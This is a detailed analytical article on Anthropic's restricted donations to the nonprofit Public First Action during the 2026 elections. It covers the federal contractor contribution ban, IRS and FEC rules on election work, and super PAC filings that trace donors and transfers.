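The FEC could not have fined anyone during the 2026 campaign because it had lost its quorum in the spring of 2025. In October, CBS News reported in *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) that the FEC was down to two members. By early December it had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). A Senate committee had advanced two Republican nominees on 1 December, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The full Senate was expected to vote on them on the evening of 7 December. Confirming both would give the FEC four members, the minimum for enforcement, and all four would have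 to agree before it could act.

The ban still poses a risk to a company in Anthropic's position. The time limit for seeking civil penalties is five years, so a revived FEC could still take up a gift from February 2026. The Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations without waiting for the FEC. The government was also telling a court that it could not trust Anthropic, and an illegal political gift by a contractor, announced on the contractor's own website, would have been useful evidence for that claim.

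### What the law still allows

A contractor that wants to support candidates has two lawful channels for federal elections, and Anthropic's people have used both.

One is a corporate PAC, which the law calls a separate segregated fund. The company may set up and run the committee and pay its overheads, but all money for candidates must come from voluntary gifts, mostly from executives and other eligible employees. Unlike a super PAC, a corporate PAC can give money directly to a campaign. Anthropic registered one, called AnthroPAC, on 3 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that it would give to both parties and that each employee could contribute up to $5,000 a year. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* added that a bipartisan board would oversee it.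 Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have similar committees.

AnthroPAC can't replace a $20 million gift, because raising that much in a year would require 4,000 employees to each give the maximum. A corporate PAC is mainly useful for maintaining relations with sitting members of Congress, who notice cheques of a few thousand dollars.

The ban doesn't apply to a contractor's shareholders, officers or employees when they spend their own money, and an individual can give a super PAC any amount. Amodei and several colleagues gave to the Public First network's super PACs in this way. But Bloomberg Government's column warned that the FEC may treat a gift as the company's if the company reimburses its staff or even helps too much with the arrangements. In February 2025 the contractor PacMar Technologies agreed to pay $325,000, more than any company in the table, for using contractor funds to make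 contributions under another name. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic reimbursed anyone.

### A legal motive or a political one?

Anthropic's public statements about the gifts don't explain why it restricted them. There is good circumstantial evidence that it did so for legal reasons. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when Transformer asked about the contractor ban, and its spokesperson's phrase, "to influence federal elections", matches the scope of the ban almost exactly. The *Washington Examiner*'s article had also given the company plenty of warning.

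However, the timing is weaker evidence than it looks for why Anthropic restricted its gift. It explains why the company spoke up in April, but a company with a different reason for the restriction would also have mentioned it when a reporter asked about campaign finance law, since it was the best available answer.

The actions of Anthropic and its staff around the same time are more telling. Less than two weeks before Transformer's report, the company set up a PAC to give to candidates, and a few weeks after the report, its chief executive gave to a super PAC. This is what one would expect if Anthropic was willing to take part in elections and was following its lawyers' advice about how. It would be strange if the company wanted to stay out of electoral politics on principle or because it feared a backlash.

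A political motive is still possible. Anthropic was in a delicate negotiation with a Republican administration when it made the first gift, and it might have wanted to say that it wasn't paying to defeat the president's allies. No public statement, document or press report supports this. The company's silence is also evidence against it, because a restriction couldn't placate anyone who didn't know about it. When Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company on 27 February, the press had been describing it as a donor to election campaigns for two weeks. Anthropic had good reason to mention the restriction then, but waited until April. The restriction probably dated from the original gift, in which case it couldn't have been a response to Trump's order.

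The July wording is the only piece of evidence that the contractor ban doesn't explain, because it also covers state and local elections, which the ban exempts. There could be practical reasons for this, since some states have their own pay-to-play laws and "no elections" is easier to explain and enforce than "no federal elections". But the wording would also fit a company that wanted to keep its name out of governors' races for political reasons.

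## What the restricted money can pay for

Anthropic's condition allowed Public First Action to spend the money on lobbying, polling, research and staff. The group could also buy advertisements, including some that praised politicians who were running for office that year. The IRS and the FEC differ on when such an advertisement counts as education and when it counts as election work, and Anthropic hasn't said whether its agreement follows either agency's definition.

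### How much election work the tax rules allow

The tax code requires a 501(c)(4) organisation to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, and under the regulations, campaigning for or against candidates isn't social welfare. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia has pointed out that these rules together seem to forbid any election work. The court added that the IRS made the rule less clear in 1967, when it ruled that a group didn't qualify because rating candidates was its "primary activity". That ruling implied that a group could do some election work if it mainly did something else. The IRS now states this as the rule, though it may tax the group's political spending.

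The IRS page gives no percentage for "primary". It is customarily read as half, which has some support in IRS training materials released in January 2014 through a freedom of information request. According to Bond Case Briefs' *EO Training Materials Suggest 51 Percent Threshold for Social Welfare Activity* (2014), the materials for staff who decide on exemptions defined "exclusively" as "primarily" and suggested 51 percent as the threshold. But training materials aren't law, and Transformer thought Public First Action might have to keep its election work well below half.

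It isn't clear what the percentage would measure, either. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* listed how to measure campaign activity as an open question. Spending is the easiest to count, but a group whose volunteers knock on doors for a candidate may spend very little and still do mostly election work.

The IRS can also disagree with a group about which of its messages are political. In *Determination Letter 202022009* (2020), the IRS refused the exemption to an organisation that put its political activity at less than a third of its spending. The IRS put it at about 60 percent of direct spending. Many of the group's communications appeared around election time, identified the candidates, discussed issues on which they differed, and had no connection to any scheduled legislative action. An advertisement can fit that description without asking anyone to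 vote. The letter isn't a precedent for other groups, but it shows how the agency reasons.

A group that did too much election work could lose its tax status. The Congressional Research Service noted that critics sometimes also want such groups to register as political committees, which have to disclose their donors and follow federal rules on who may give, including a ban on contributions from federal contractors. Registering would be a particular problem for Public First Action, which has taken $40 million from a government contractor.

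### When election law applies to an advertisement

The FEC's main test is whether an advertisement contains express advocacy. The FEC's *Public communications* defines this as a message that "unmistakably urges" the election or defeat of an identifiable federal candidate. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, gives examples such as "re-elect your Congressman", "Smith for Congress" and "vote against Old Hickory". An advertisement that praises a senator's bill and asks viewers to phone the senator's office is normally not express advocacy.

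A second rule depends on timing. An electioneering communication, as the FEC's *Making electioneering communications* defines it, is a broadcast, cable or satellite advertisement that meets three conditions:

- it refers to an identifiable federal candidate;
- it runs within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election;
- at least 50,000 people in the candidate's district or state can receive it.

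The advertisement doesn't have to praise, criticise or ask for anything. For the 2026 general election the 60 days began on 4 September.

This rule requires disclosure but allows corporations, including nonprofits, to buy such advertisements. According to the law firm Wiley's *Countdown to the 2026 Midterm Election* (2026), a corporation that spends more than $10,000 on them in a year must report to the FEC within 24 hours and include details of people who gave for that purpose. The rule doesn't cover online video, mail or candidates for state office. A nonprofit could therefore run an online advertisement about a senator's record on AI the day before the election, and neither FEC test would apply as long as the advertisement didn't urge a vote for or against a candidate.

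The IRS might well count that same advertisement as election work because of its timing. This is the main practical difference between the two sets of rules. Transformer argued that one of Public First Action's advertisements might not be political activity under the IRS's definition because it didn't directly tell viewers how to vote, but that reasoning fits the FEC's test better than the IRS's.

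### The Gottheimer advertisement

Transformer was referring to an advertisement about Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey. The advertisement said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told viewers to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards".

Telecomlive's repost of a news report, *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC begins an ad blitz*, describes either the same advertisement or another from the same campaign. The ad opened with pictures of AI-generated women smiling on social media and asked people in northern New Jersey to tell their representative to vote against a bill that would stop states from protecting residents against AI scams. Gottheimer was an obvious person to lobby because he co-chaired a new House commission on AI. The headline attributes the campaign to a super PAC, while Transformer attributes it to the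 nonprofit. If a super PAC did pay, none of the money could have been Anthropic's under the restriction.

The wording Transformer quoted isn't express advocacy. "Needs leaders like" comes close to an endorsement, but viewers are asked only to make a phone call. The timing rule didn't apply either. Transformer described the advertisement in mid-April, more than 30 days before New Jersey's primary in early June.

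The IRS would have a harder decision, though probably not a very hard one. The advertisement named Gottheimer and praised him to his own voters in a year when his seat was up for election. But it ran more than six months before the general election, and the version in the news report concerned a specific bill he could vote on. Under most readings of the restriction, Anthropic's money could reasonably pay for an advertisement like this. It might also have helped Gottheimer a little, as nearly any favourable advertisement would.

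### The July campaign for conservatives

The $15 million campaign that Public First Action announced on 17 July is harder to classify. It was aimed at the political right and began with more than $7 million in advertising about four Republicans: Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds. Some of the money was for polling conservatives about AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the campaign as support for Republican candidates in the midterms, while Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*, described its aim as raising support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives.

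The choice of politicians gives some support to each description. Hawley wasn't a candidate in 2026 at all, since Missouri had re-elected him two years earlier. The other three were, but the FEC's timing rule would have treated them differently:

| Politician | Election in 2026 | Would a television advertisement in early August be an electioneering communication? |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | None | No |
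| Tom Cotton | Re-election to the Senate from Arkansas | No. Arkansas had held its primary in March, and the 60 days before the general election had not begun |
| Ashley Moody | Special election to the Senate from Florida | Yes. Florida held its primary later that month |
| Byron Donalds | Governor of Florida | No. The rule covers only federal candidates |

These answers assume that the advertisements were on television and did not expressly ask for votes.

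The advertisements did have a legislative purpose. Axios reported that further advertisements over the following month would support a dozen Republicans who had backed bills to tighten control over semiconductors and sensitive technology. Others would support members who had worked to keep a federal override of state AI laws out of the annual defence bill. Thanking legislators for their position on a pending bill is ordinary lobbying, and it is useful whether or not they face voters soon.

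Leading the Future had already committed $5 million to making Donalds governor, so Public First Action had little reason to think that his campaign needed its help. It did have a reason to remind him and other Republicans that AI safeguards had support on the right. Still, an advertisement that praises a candidate for governor a few weeks before his primary is likely to help him, whatever its sponsor intends. Four days after the project was announced, Anthropic publicly ruled out the use of its money to influence state elections. If the agreement defines "influence" broadly, Public First Action would have been wise to pay for the Donalds advertisement with money from other donors.

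Nobody outside the group knows whose money it used. Some of the $15 million could have come from Anthropic's first gift, and the polling and the Hawley advertisement would have been the safest uses for that gift.

### What the super PACs' advertisements said

The network's super PACs did not need to talk about policy and often left it out. Koltai's study for Bellingcat covered more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates, from both Leading the Future's side and Public First Action's. The article's examples come from Google's public archive of political ads and cover January to 23 October 2026.

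Koltai found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. They also praised or attacked President Trump depending on the audience. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior", and another that said Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, had "fought back against MAGA". The Public First network did much the same in Texas, where Defending Our Values advertised for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy advertised for the Democrat Colin Allred. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI.

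Other reporters had noticed the same thing earlier in the year. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the Gober advertisement came closest to the subject in a line about investing in Texas technology to "defeat China". American Mission, the Leading the Future affiliate that supports Republicans, spent about $372,000 airing it before the March primary, and Gober won the nomination. In June, a report carried by ArcaMax (2026) quoted an advertisement praising Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for "standing up to big pharma" and fighting for local jobs. The reporter thought such advertisements were so generic that an AI might have written them.

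Koltai's study has the broadest evidence of the three, but it covers only online video, so it leaves out television and mail, including the mailers that Defending Our Values sent in Texas. It also omits the last eleven days of the campaign. "Often" is imprecise and doesn't show that the two networks avoided the subject equally. Most importantly for Anthropic, these were super PAC advertisements, which are weak evidence of what Public First Action bought in its own name. The examples of those purchases that reporters have described were all about AI.

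This difference makes sense because a super PAC wants its candidate to win and talks about whatever moves voters in that district, while a nonprofit that wants to count an advertisement as education has to talk about policy. Nobody could plausibly have called the Gober or Hoyle advertisements education about AI, even if they had ended with a request to phone the candidate instead of a request for votes.

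The restriction therefore limited what Anthropic's own money could buy. That money could pay for ads praising Cotton's record on chips, but not for ads telling Texans that Allred would stand up to Trump. If AI doesn't decide most people's votes, the first kind of ad is a poor substitute for the second in a close race.

### How a restricted gift can free other money

Public First Action also had money from other donors, and Anthropic's restricted gift could free up that money for elections. Suppose the group had planned to spend $10 million from other donors on issue advertisements. If Anthropic's gift pays for those advertisements instead, the group can send that $10 million to its super PACs. Election spending would then rise by $10 million, even though the group had followed the restriction exactly.

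Under the tax rules, election work must stay below about half of the group's total spending, so each dollar the group spends on education lets it spend nearly another dollar on elections. Restricted money is well suited to paying for the education work.

Federal filings show that by 30 September Public First Action had given about $24.3 million to its own super PACs and $2 million to another, for a total of about $26.3 million in election spending. Under the customary test, the group needed to spend more than that on other work, or more than $52.6 million overall. Anthropic's two gifts, which totaled $40 million, could have covered the education half with $13.7 million left over. Other donors could then have funded the entire election half, and nearly all of their money could have gone into elections.

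The arithmetic makes this possible, but there is no proof that it happened. Public First Action also had other money for education. It had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, including $20 million from Anthropic, so at least $60 million came from other donors. That $60 million alone could support just under $30 million of election work if the group spent the rest on other things. This is more than the $26.3 million it had passed on by the end of September.

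The result depends heavily on where the tax limit lies. The table shows the same calculation for the customary limit of one half and for two stricter limits that a cautious lawyer might prefer.

| Largest share allowed for election work | Other spending needed to balance $26.3 million | Could Anthropic's $40 million cover it alone? | Most election work that $60 million from other donors could support alone |
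|---|---|---|---|
| Just under half | $26.3 million | Yes | $30 million |
| 40 percent | $39.5 million | Yes, barely | $24 million |
| One third | $52.6 million | No | $20 million |

Under the customary test, the group didn't need Anthropic's money to stay within the tax rules. With a limit of 40 percent, the other donors' money would have fallen about $2 million short of supporting what the group sent to super PACs, and with a limit of one third, about $6 million short. Anthropic's gifts could have covered either shortfall.

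These figures are rough. The $80 million is the group's own figure and may include money that donors gave directly to the super PACs, and any gifts after June would raise the other donors' share. The tax test concerns what a group does, so money counts towards the education half only once the group has spent it. Some of Anthropic's second gift may still have been unspent on 30 September. The IRS could also consider staff and volunteer time.

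The IRS might also reclassify some spending. If it treated the whole $15 million conservative campaign as election work, and Public First Action had spent all of it by then, election spending would rise to $41.3 million. Anthropic's $40 million could no longer balance that by itself.

The group's full accounts would settle some of this, but they aren't public. A 501(c)(4) organisation doesn't have to disclose how much it has raised or spent until it files its annual report with the IRS, as Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explained about a different AI group. Records of Public First Action's election spending should appear sooner. In federal races, the group reports advertisements to the FEC, and super PACs have to report the gifts it makes to them. Each state has its own reporting rules for state elections.

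### Did the restriction keep money out of the elections?

The restriction severely limited what Anthropic's money could pay for, as Transformer argued in April. Transformer also argued that this cast doubt on whether Public First Action could compete with Leading the Future, but that follows only if Public First Action was short of unrestricted money, and it probably wasn't.

If Anthropic had given its $40 million to Public First Action without conditions, the group still could not have spent any more on elections. With or without the restriction, it would have about $100 million, and the customary tax test would limit its election work to just under $50 million. Other donors' $60 million is enough to pay for all of that. As long as other donors have together given at least as much as Anthropic, the restriction does not reduce what the group can spend on elections. This was probably already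 the case in February, when Carson said that the group had raised nearly $50 million, because at most $20 million of that was Anthropic's.

This argument assumes that the other donors left the group free to use their money in elections. Some of them may have imposed conditions too, but there is no public information about this. People who give to a nonprofit rather than its super PACs may want privacy, but they may also care more about legislation than about candidates. If half of the $60 million carried a restriction like Anthropic's, the group would have had only $30 million for elections, and Anthropic's condition would have started to matter.

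The comparison is very different if the alternative was a gift to a super PAC, which could have spent all $40 million on candidates. Many people believed in February that Anthropic had made such a gift, but the contractor ban prohibited it, so the law is the main reason the money stayed out of elections.

It is harder to say whether the gifts increased election spending. If Public First Action would have run the same issue advertisements anyway, the gifts freed up money for its super PACs, as critics of restricted gifts would expect. If it ran them only because Anthropic paid, the gifts funded additional public education and freed up nothing. The gifts probably did some of both. A group whose purpose is to promote AI safeguards would surely have done some public education without Anthropic, but it's hard to believe it would have spent another $40 million on it.

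The group's transfers to super PACs suggest that it wasn't putting all its unrestricted money into elections. By 30 September it had sent them less than half of the $60 million or more that other donors had given, and at least $33.7 million of those donors' money had gone elsewhere or was still unspent. If the restriction had been limiting how much the super PACs received, one would expect the unrestricted money to have run out first. This is only moderate evidence, because the group may have been saving some of the money for October or spending it on election advertisements in its own name.

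Anthropic must have known that its gifts might free up other money, because the group's super PACs were public knowledge before the first gift and had spent heavily by the time of the second. This doesn't make the gifts illegal earmarking. But Anthropic's statement that its money could not be used to influence elections, while accurate about its own dollars, does little to show how the gifts affected the network's election spending.

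## What federal filings show about who paid

Federal filings show that by 30 September, Public First Action had given its three super PACs about $24.3 million, more than four-fifths of everything they had received from outside the network. The filings do not name anyone who gave the nonprofit this money, so the case that none of it came from Anthropic has to be made by elimination.

### Fast reports on spending, slow reports on donors

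For most of the campaign, super PACs have 48 hours to report spending of $10,000 or more on candidates. In the last 20 days before an election, they have 24 hours to report $1,000 or more, according to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, a running list of these reports. On 24 April, for example, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported spending $75,720 two days earlier on producing and placing digital advertising for Brian Poindexter, a Democratic House candidate in Ohio.

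Donors appear only on a longer form, which covers everything a committee takes in and pays out, including overheads and transfers to other committees. In an election year, the quarterly versions are due on 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and a year-end version on 31 January. A super PAC that spends on a primary may also have to report shortly before it. Defending Our Values' pre-primary report for Utah covers only the week from 28 May to 3 June. The PAC raised nothing that week and spent $344,792.50, mostly on mailers for House candidates in Georgia and Utah.

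The same report lists only $461,000 in contributions to the PAC for the year. It lists another $4,866,483.90 further down, on a line for other receipts such as dividends and interest. That is almost exactly the amount Transformer's tracker shows coming from Public First Action in the same period, so anyone who looked only at contributions would have missed 91 percent of the money.

Many readers use a tracker instead. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the publication chose a list of PACs with known ties to the AI industry and downloads their new filings from the FEC every six hours. The software takes donors and transfers from the long forms, and independent expenditures from both the long forms and the 24-hour reports. Amended filings replace earlier versions. The software also groups donors by employer, allowing for different spellings of a company's name, and follows earmarked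 contributions through intermediaries to the committee that receives them. It can follow a contribution only if the intermediary reports whose money it is passing on. Public First Action doesn't have to, so the tracker can't connect the money it passes on to the original donors.

Transformer's tracker pages need checking against the original filings. Its page on the Public First super PAC lists one transfer to another PAC, $2 million on 12 June, but Public First's own report for April to June lists four, worth $3.3 million in total. The tracker also lists "Public First Action" and "Public First Action Inc" as separate donors, so a reader has to add the two to get the nonprofit's total.

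Some discrepancies come from the committees' own filings. FEC staff kept reviewing filings while the agency had too few commissioners to enforce the law, and on 1 July they wrote to Jobs and Democracy PAC about late spending reports and entries that didn't match. In the PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), the treasurer said the committee had tightened its procedures and attributed the mismatches to the FEC's software. In one case, the advertising firm Bryson Gillette had fully refunded a payment for digital advertising, but the payment still appeared as an independent expenditure and the refund as a receipt, so the PAC's total receipts include money that didn't come from donors.

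### What the public could see, and when

When Transformer published its April report, the public could see $3.48 million in spending but only $50,000 from the nonprofit. The first-quarter filings accounted for most of the difference. Dated entries collected by Citation Needed show that Public First Action gave its super PACs $5.5 million between 17 and 24 February, more than enough to pay for all the spending they had reported.

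This answered only part of Transformer's question. The nonprofit had paid for most of the advertisements, but nobody outside the organization knew who had funded it.

Public First Action gave another $3 million on 16 April, within a day or so of Transformer's report. If the February entries are complete, about $18.8 million of the $24.3 million arrived after the end of March. Most of the money therefore probably arrived after Anthropic had publicly ruled out this use of its gift, when a breach would have embarrassed both organisations more than in February.

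Personal gifts to the Public First super PAC took longer to become public. Dario Amodei gave his $1 million on 4 May, and the committee disclosed it ten weeks later, on 15 July, after New York's primary. If he had given to Jobs and Democracy instead, his name should have appeared in June, because that PAC had to file a pre-primary report covering 1 April to 3 June. There is no evidence that Amodei or the network chose this route for the delay, and giving to the central committee is also the obvious choice for someone who wants to support candidates of both parties.

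The donor totals in this section end on 30 September because the tracker's totals still ended there at its last update, on 1 and 2 December. The next large set of filings covers 15 October to 23 November. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, filed its report for that period on 3 December.

Those reports may reveal late donors, but they probably won't change the overall picture of who paid. By 1 December, Jobs and Democracy had reported $18.49 million in independent expenditures and Defending Our Values $7.88 million. Each had taken in more than that by the end of September, so the money already disclosed could have paid for all of these expenditures.

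### Adding up the money

Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and its pages for the other two committees give these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Super PAC | Total receipts | From Public First Action | From the Public First super PAC | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4.91 | 1.00 | – | 3.91 |
| Jobs and Democracy | 20.74 | 15.40 | 4.05 | 1.29 |
| Defending Our Values | 8.41 | 7.94 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
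| All three | 34.06 | 24.34 | 4.35 | 5.37 |

Adding the three totals counts some money twice. When Amodei gave $1 million to Public First and that committee passed it to Jobs and Democracy, both committees reported it as a receipt. Subtracting the $4.35 million that Public First passed on leaves about $29.7 million from outside the three committees. Public First Action gave 82 percent of that.

Jobs and Democracy's receipts include $979,408 from Bryson Gillette, which is very probably the advertising refund the treasurer described. Excluding that payment, the super PACs received about $28.7 million in new money, and the nonprofit's share rises slightly to 85 percent.

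The FEC's pages support these figures. Public First reported receipts of $4,910,450 by 30 June, and the tracker shows the same rounded total three months later, so the committee raised little or nothing over the summer. It reported transferring $4.34 million to other committees, $10,000 less than the two recipients' figures suggest, but the difference is too small to matter here. Koltai, who read the filings separately for Bellingcat, also found that the nonprofit had given the three super PACs $1 million, $15.4 million and $7.9 million.

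### The donors with names

Individuals gave the super PACs about $4.3 million. Nine people account for nearly all of it:

| Donor | Employer given in the filings | Public First | Jobs and Democracy | Defending Our Values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $999,900 | – | $5,000 | $1,004,900 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 | – | – | $1,000,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
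| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 | – | – | $500,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 | – | – | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 | – | – | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 | – | – | $250,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | – | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | – | $75,000 | – | $75,000 |

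The smaller donors include Steven Adler of Clear-Eyed AI, who gave $10,000, and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic, who gave $5,000. Lofgren, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, gave slightly more than Amodei, who got the press coverage.

Including Jermyn's gift, six Anthropic employees gave $3,359,900. That is more than three-quarters of the money from individuals, but only about 12 percent of all the new money the super PACs received.

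Press totals for the staff were lower because they covered fewer gifts. In April, Axios had only the first-quarter filings and mentioned gifts of up to $100,000 to Defending Our Values from employees of Anthropic and Adobe. Three months later, Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) counted Amodei's gift and more than $2 million from five colleagues. That total was correct for Public First, the article's subject, but omitted the $205,000 that Leike and Lofgren gave to the other two committees.

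Citation Needed's figure of $3,154,900 for "Anthropic PBC" omits the same $205,000, probably because the committees wrote the employer's name differently. Public First's filing uses the full legal name, "Anthropic PBC", while the other two committees' donor lists use "Anthropic". A database that treats these as two employers will split the total.

None of this money came from Anthropic itself, which doesn't appear as a donor to any of the three super PACs. The filings list employers because federal law requires committees to ask individual donors for them. The Washington Examiner made the common mistake of attributing an employee's donation to the employer when it reported that Public First had received $5,000 "from Anthropic rival OpenAI". The donor was Dillon Bowen, an OpenAI employee.

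The filings also make it possible to trace where much of the employees' money went. Super PACs pool their receipts, which normally prevents this, but Public First had little in the bank that spring. It began April with $445,842, and Amodei's was the only large gift it received before June. Between 22 May and 3 June it sent Jobs and Democracy $1.3 million, of which at least $854,000 must have been Amodei's.

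Public First then had less than $150,000 left. Between 8 and 11 June, four other Anthropic employees and Woolverton gave it $2.4 million. On 12 June it sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was spending heavily on Alex Bores' primary campaign in New York. Even if all of Woolverton's money and all of the committee's April balance went into these transfers, at least $2.6 million must have come from people who worked at Anthropic.

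So Anthropic's employees helped pay for the network's election work, and the press was partly right to associate the company with it. Public First Action doesn't publish its bank balances or the dates of its gifts. If it did, the same arithmetic might show whether Anthropic's corporate money also paid for that work.

### Was any of the $24.3 million Anthropic's?

If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition, all $24.3 million must have come from its other donors, none of whom it has ever named.

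This argument rests on a premise that outsiders can't verify, but other donors appear to have given enough to cover the $26.3 million that the nonprofit gave to super PACs inside and outside the network. The group claimed to have raised more than $80 million, Axios reported on 30 June, which implies at least $60 million from others, more than twice what the super PACs received from the nonprofit.

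The group may have counted the $4.3 million that individuals gave directly to the super PACs as part of its own fundraising. Subtracting that money still leaves more than twice the amount it needed to make the transfers without Anthropic's money. The group would have needed Anthropic's money only if it had overstated its fundraising by roughly $30 million or more.

A sceptic could also reasonably suspect from the dates that Anthropic's $20 million had made the transfers possible. The nonprofit sent the first large ones, worth $1 million together, on 17 February, five days after Anthropic announced its gift, and had moved the full $5.5 million a week later.

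But Brad Carson said that month that other donors had already given almost $30 million, more than five times what the nonprofit sent out. The approaching primaries are also a good explanation for the timing. Defending Our Values was advertising in Texas, which voted in early March, and money that arrived after the vote would have been useless there. Based on Carson's mid-April figure for cash on hand, the nonprofit also had more than enough money from other donors to cover the $3 million transfer that followed.

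All these comparisons rely on the group's own fundraising claims, which the filings can't confirm. The filings account for less than a third of the $80 million and show only the minimum the group has raised. A group may also count promised gifts that haven't arrived, and Public First Action had an incentive to define "raised" broadly because a large total impresses politicians, donors and opponents. Leading the Future's April claim to have raised more than $140 million is also hard to check because it included affiliated groups.

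There is some indirect support for the $80 million total. The group had given away $26.3 million by September, so it was clearly well funded, and nearly $19 million of the money for its own super PACs came after the first quarter, which fits its account of continued fundraising. These figures make it hard to believe that Anthropic was nearly its only source of money. They don't show that the total was $80 million rather than, say, $60 million, but the elimination argument would still hold at the lower figure. It would be weaker if many of the other donors had also barred the use of their money in elections.

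Even if an auditor confirmed the $80 million, that would show only that Public First Action could have followed the restriction. If it had kept all its money in one account and paid the super PACs without checking whose money it was using, the super PACs would have filed the same reports, listing Public First Action as the donor. An outsider would need the nonprofit's internal accounts to tell whether it followed the restriction.

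The filings do not list Anthropic as a donor to a super PAC, and they show no transfers larger than the other donors' money could cover. Either would have revealed a breach. The absence of Anthropic's name is weak evidence, because a company trying to hide a political gift would give through the nonprofit to keep its name out of the filings. The size of the transfers is better evidence, since a group with plenty of unrestricted money has little reason to break a promise to one of its largest donors. Anthropic's corporate money therefore probably stayed out of the super PACs, though this is not proven.

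Even then, the unnamed donors could still have a connection to Anthropic. The company's founders and employees could give their own money to the nonprofit as well as to the super PACs, and several had already shown they were willing to spend large sums on these elections. Nothing public shows whether any of them also gave to Public First Action.

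## The criticism of undisclosed donors and the replies

The week after it reported Anthropic's restriction, Transformer published a second article, about Public First Action's undisclosed donors. If Anthropic's money couldn't be spent on federal elections, other donors had paid for most of the super PACs' advertisements, and Public First Action wouldn't name them.

### Transformer's argument

Transformer accused the group of inconsistency. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

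1. Public First Action wants AI companies to be more open. Its website lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.
2. Election law makes super PACs name their donors so that voters can find out who is trying to persuade them.
3. Public First Action had given its super PACs at least $5.5 million, and their filings name the nonprofit but not the people who gave to it.
4. Anthropic, the nonprofit's only publicly known donor, had barred the use of its gift in federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from donors who remain anonymous.
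5. So Public First Action is keeping from voters the sort of information it wants AI companies to give the public.

The group wants AI companies to publish reports. According to The Texas Tribune, it also wants legal protection for whistleblowers who "expose dangerous activity by AI companies".

Transformer objected to nonprofits that fund super PACs while keeping their donors private. It thought disclosure was arguably not vital for groups that run polls or hold educational events. It named two other AI nonprofits with undisclosed donors: Build American AI, which belongs to the Leading the Future network, and Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's approach to AI. Neither was sending money to super PACs in April.

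The fourth step assumes that Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition, which it probably did. If it didn't, breaking the condition would be a more serious problem for the group than inconsistency.

Transformer had less support for describing the donors as people who had "declined to expose their identity". Some may have wanted secrecy, but others may have given to the nonprofit because it can lobby as well as fund campaigns, without knowing how much of their money would go to super PACs. The criticism applies better to Public First Action, which decided to make the transfers and could have asked its donors for permission to name them.

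### The replies

Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on its donors. The law allows this, but the reply doesn't address the charge of inconsistency.

Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was more willing to defend the practice. He had given $500,000 to the Public First super PAC, making him the network's largest named individual donor at the time. He told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". Asked why he had given to the super PAC instead, he said he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending and that Leading the Future in particular had motivated him.

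His two remarks suggest a better argument together than either does alone. If everyone else in Washington may use anonymous money, a group that refuses it gives its opponents an advantage. Similarly, a candidate who wants spending limits may still spend freely until the limits apply to everyone. But the argument holds only if Public First Action would have lost a lot of money by disclosing its donors. There is no public evidence on whether it would have, though Cohen himself gave under his own name.

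Transformer itself gave the other main reply, conceding that the two kinds of transparency serve different purposes. AI companies' disclosures help the public judge whether a model is dangerous, while campaign disclosures help prevent corruption and show voters who is behind an advertisement. Public First Action exists to reduce the risks of AI and has never claimed to be reforming American politics.

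This concession considerably weakens the charge of hypocrisy. Someone can consistently believe that the developers of a dangerous technology should publish their safety tests and that political donors may stay private. Transformer answered that in both cases disclosure lets the public check on people with power. That is true, but the same argument would apply to almost any organisation that asks another to be open.

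A more specific complaint is that voters can't tell whether the anonymous donors stand to gain from the policies they are paying to promote. AI regulation affects some companies more than others, so an advertisement paid for by Anthropic shareholders would deserve different scrutiny from an identical one paid for by a retired philanthropist. Voters can tell whether Leading the Future's donors stand to gain, because their business interests are well known.

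### How standard is it?

Cohen was right that the method is common. Shaw (2026), in *The Shell Game Donors Use to Hide Their Identities*, explained that people in politics call it "gray money" and that the nonprofit usually shares its leaders and staff with the super PAC. The party leaders in Congress all rely on such money. The campaign finance watchdog Issue One added up the amounts for the four super PACs that fight for control of the House and Senate, and Issue One's *Four main super PACs focused on control of Congress* gives these figures for January 2025 to March 2026:

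| Super PAC | Side | Total raised | Share from its affiliated nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Majority PAC | Democratic | $116 million | 29% |
| Senate Leadership Fund | Republican | $175 million | 26% |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | Republican | $110 million | 22% |
| House Majority PAC | Democratic | $91 million | 17% |
| All four | | $492 million | 24% |

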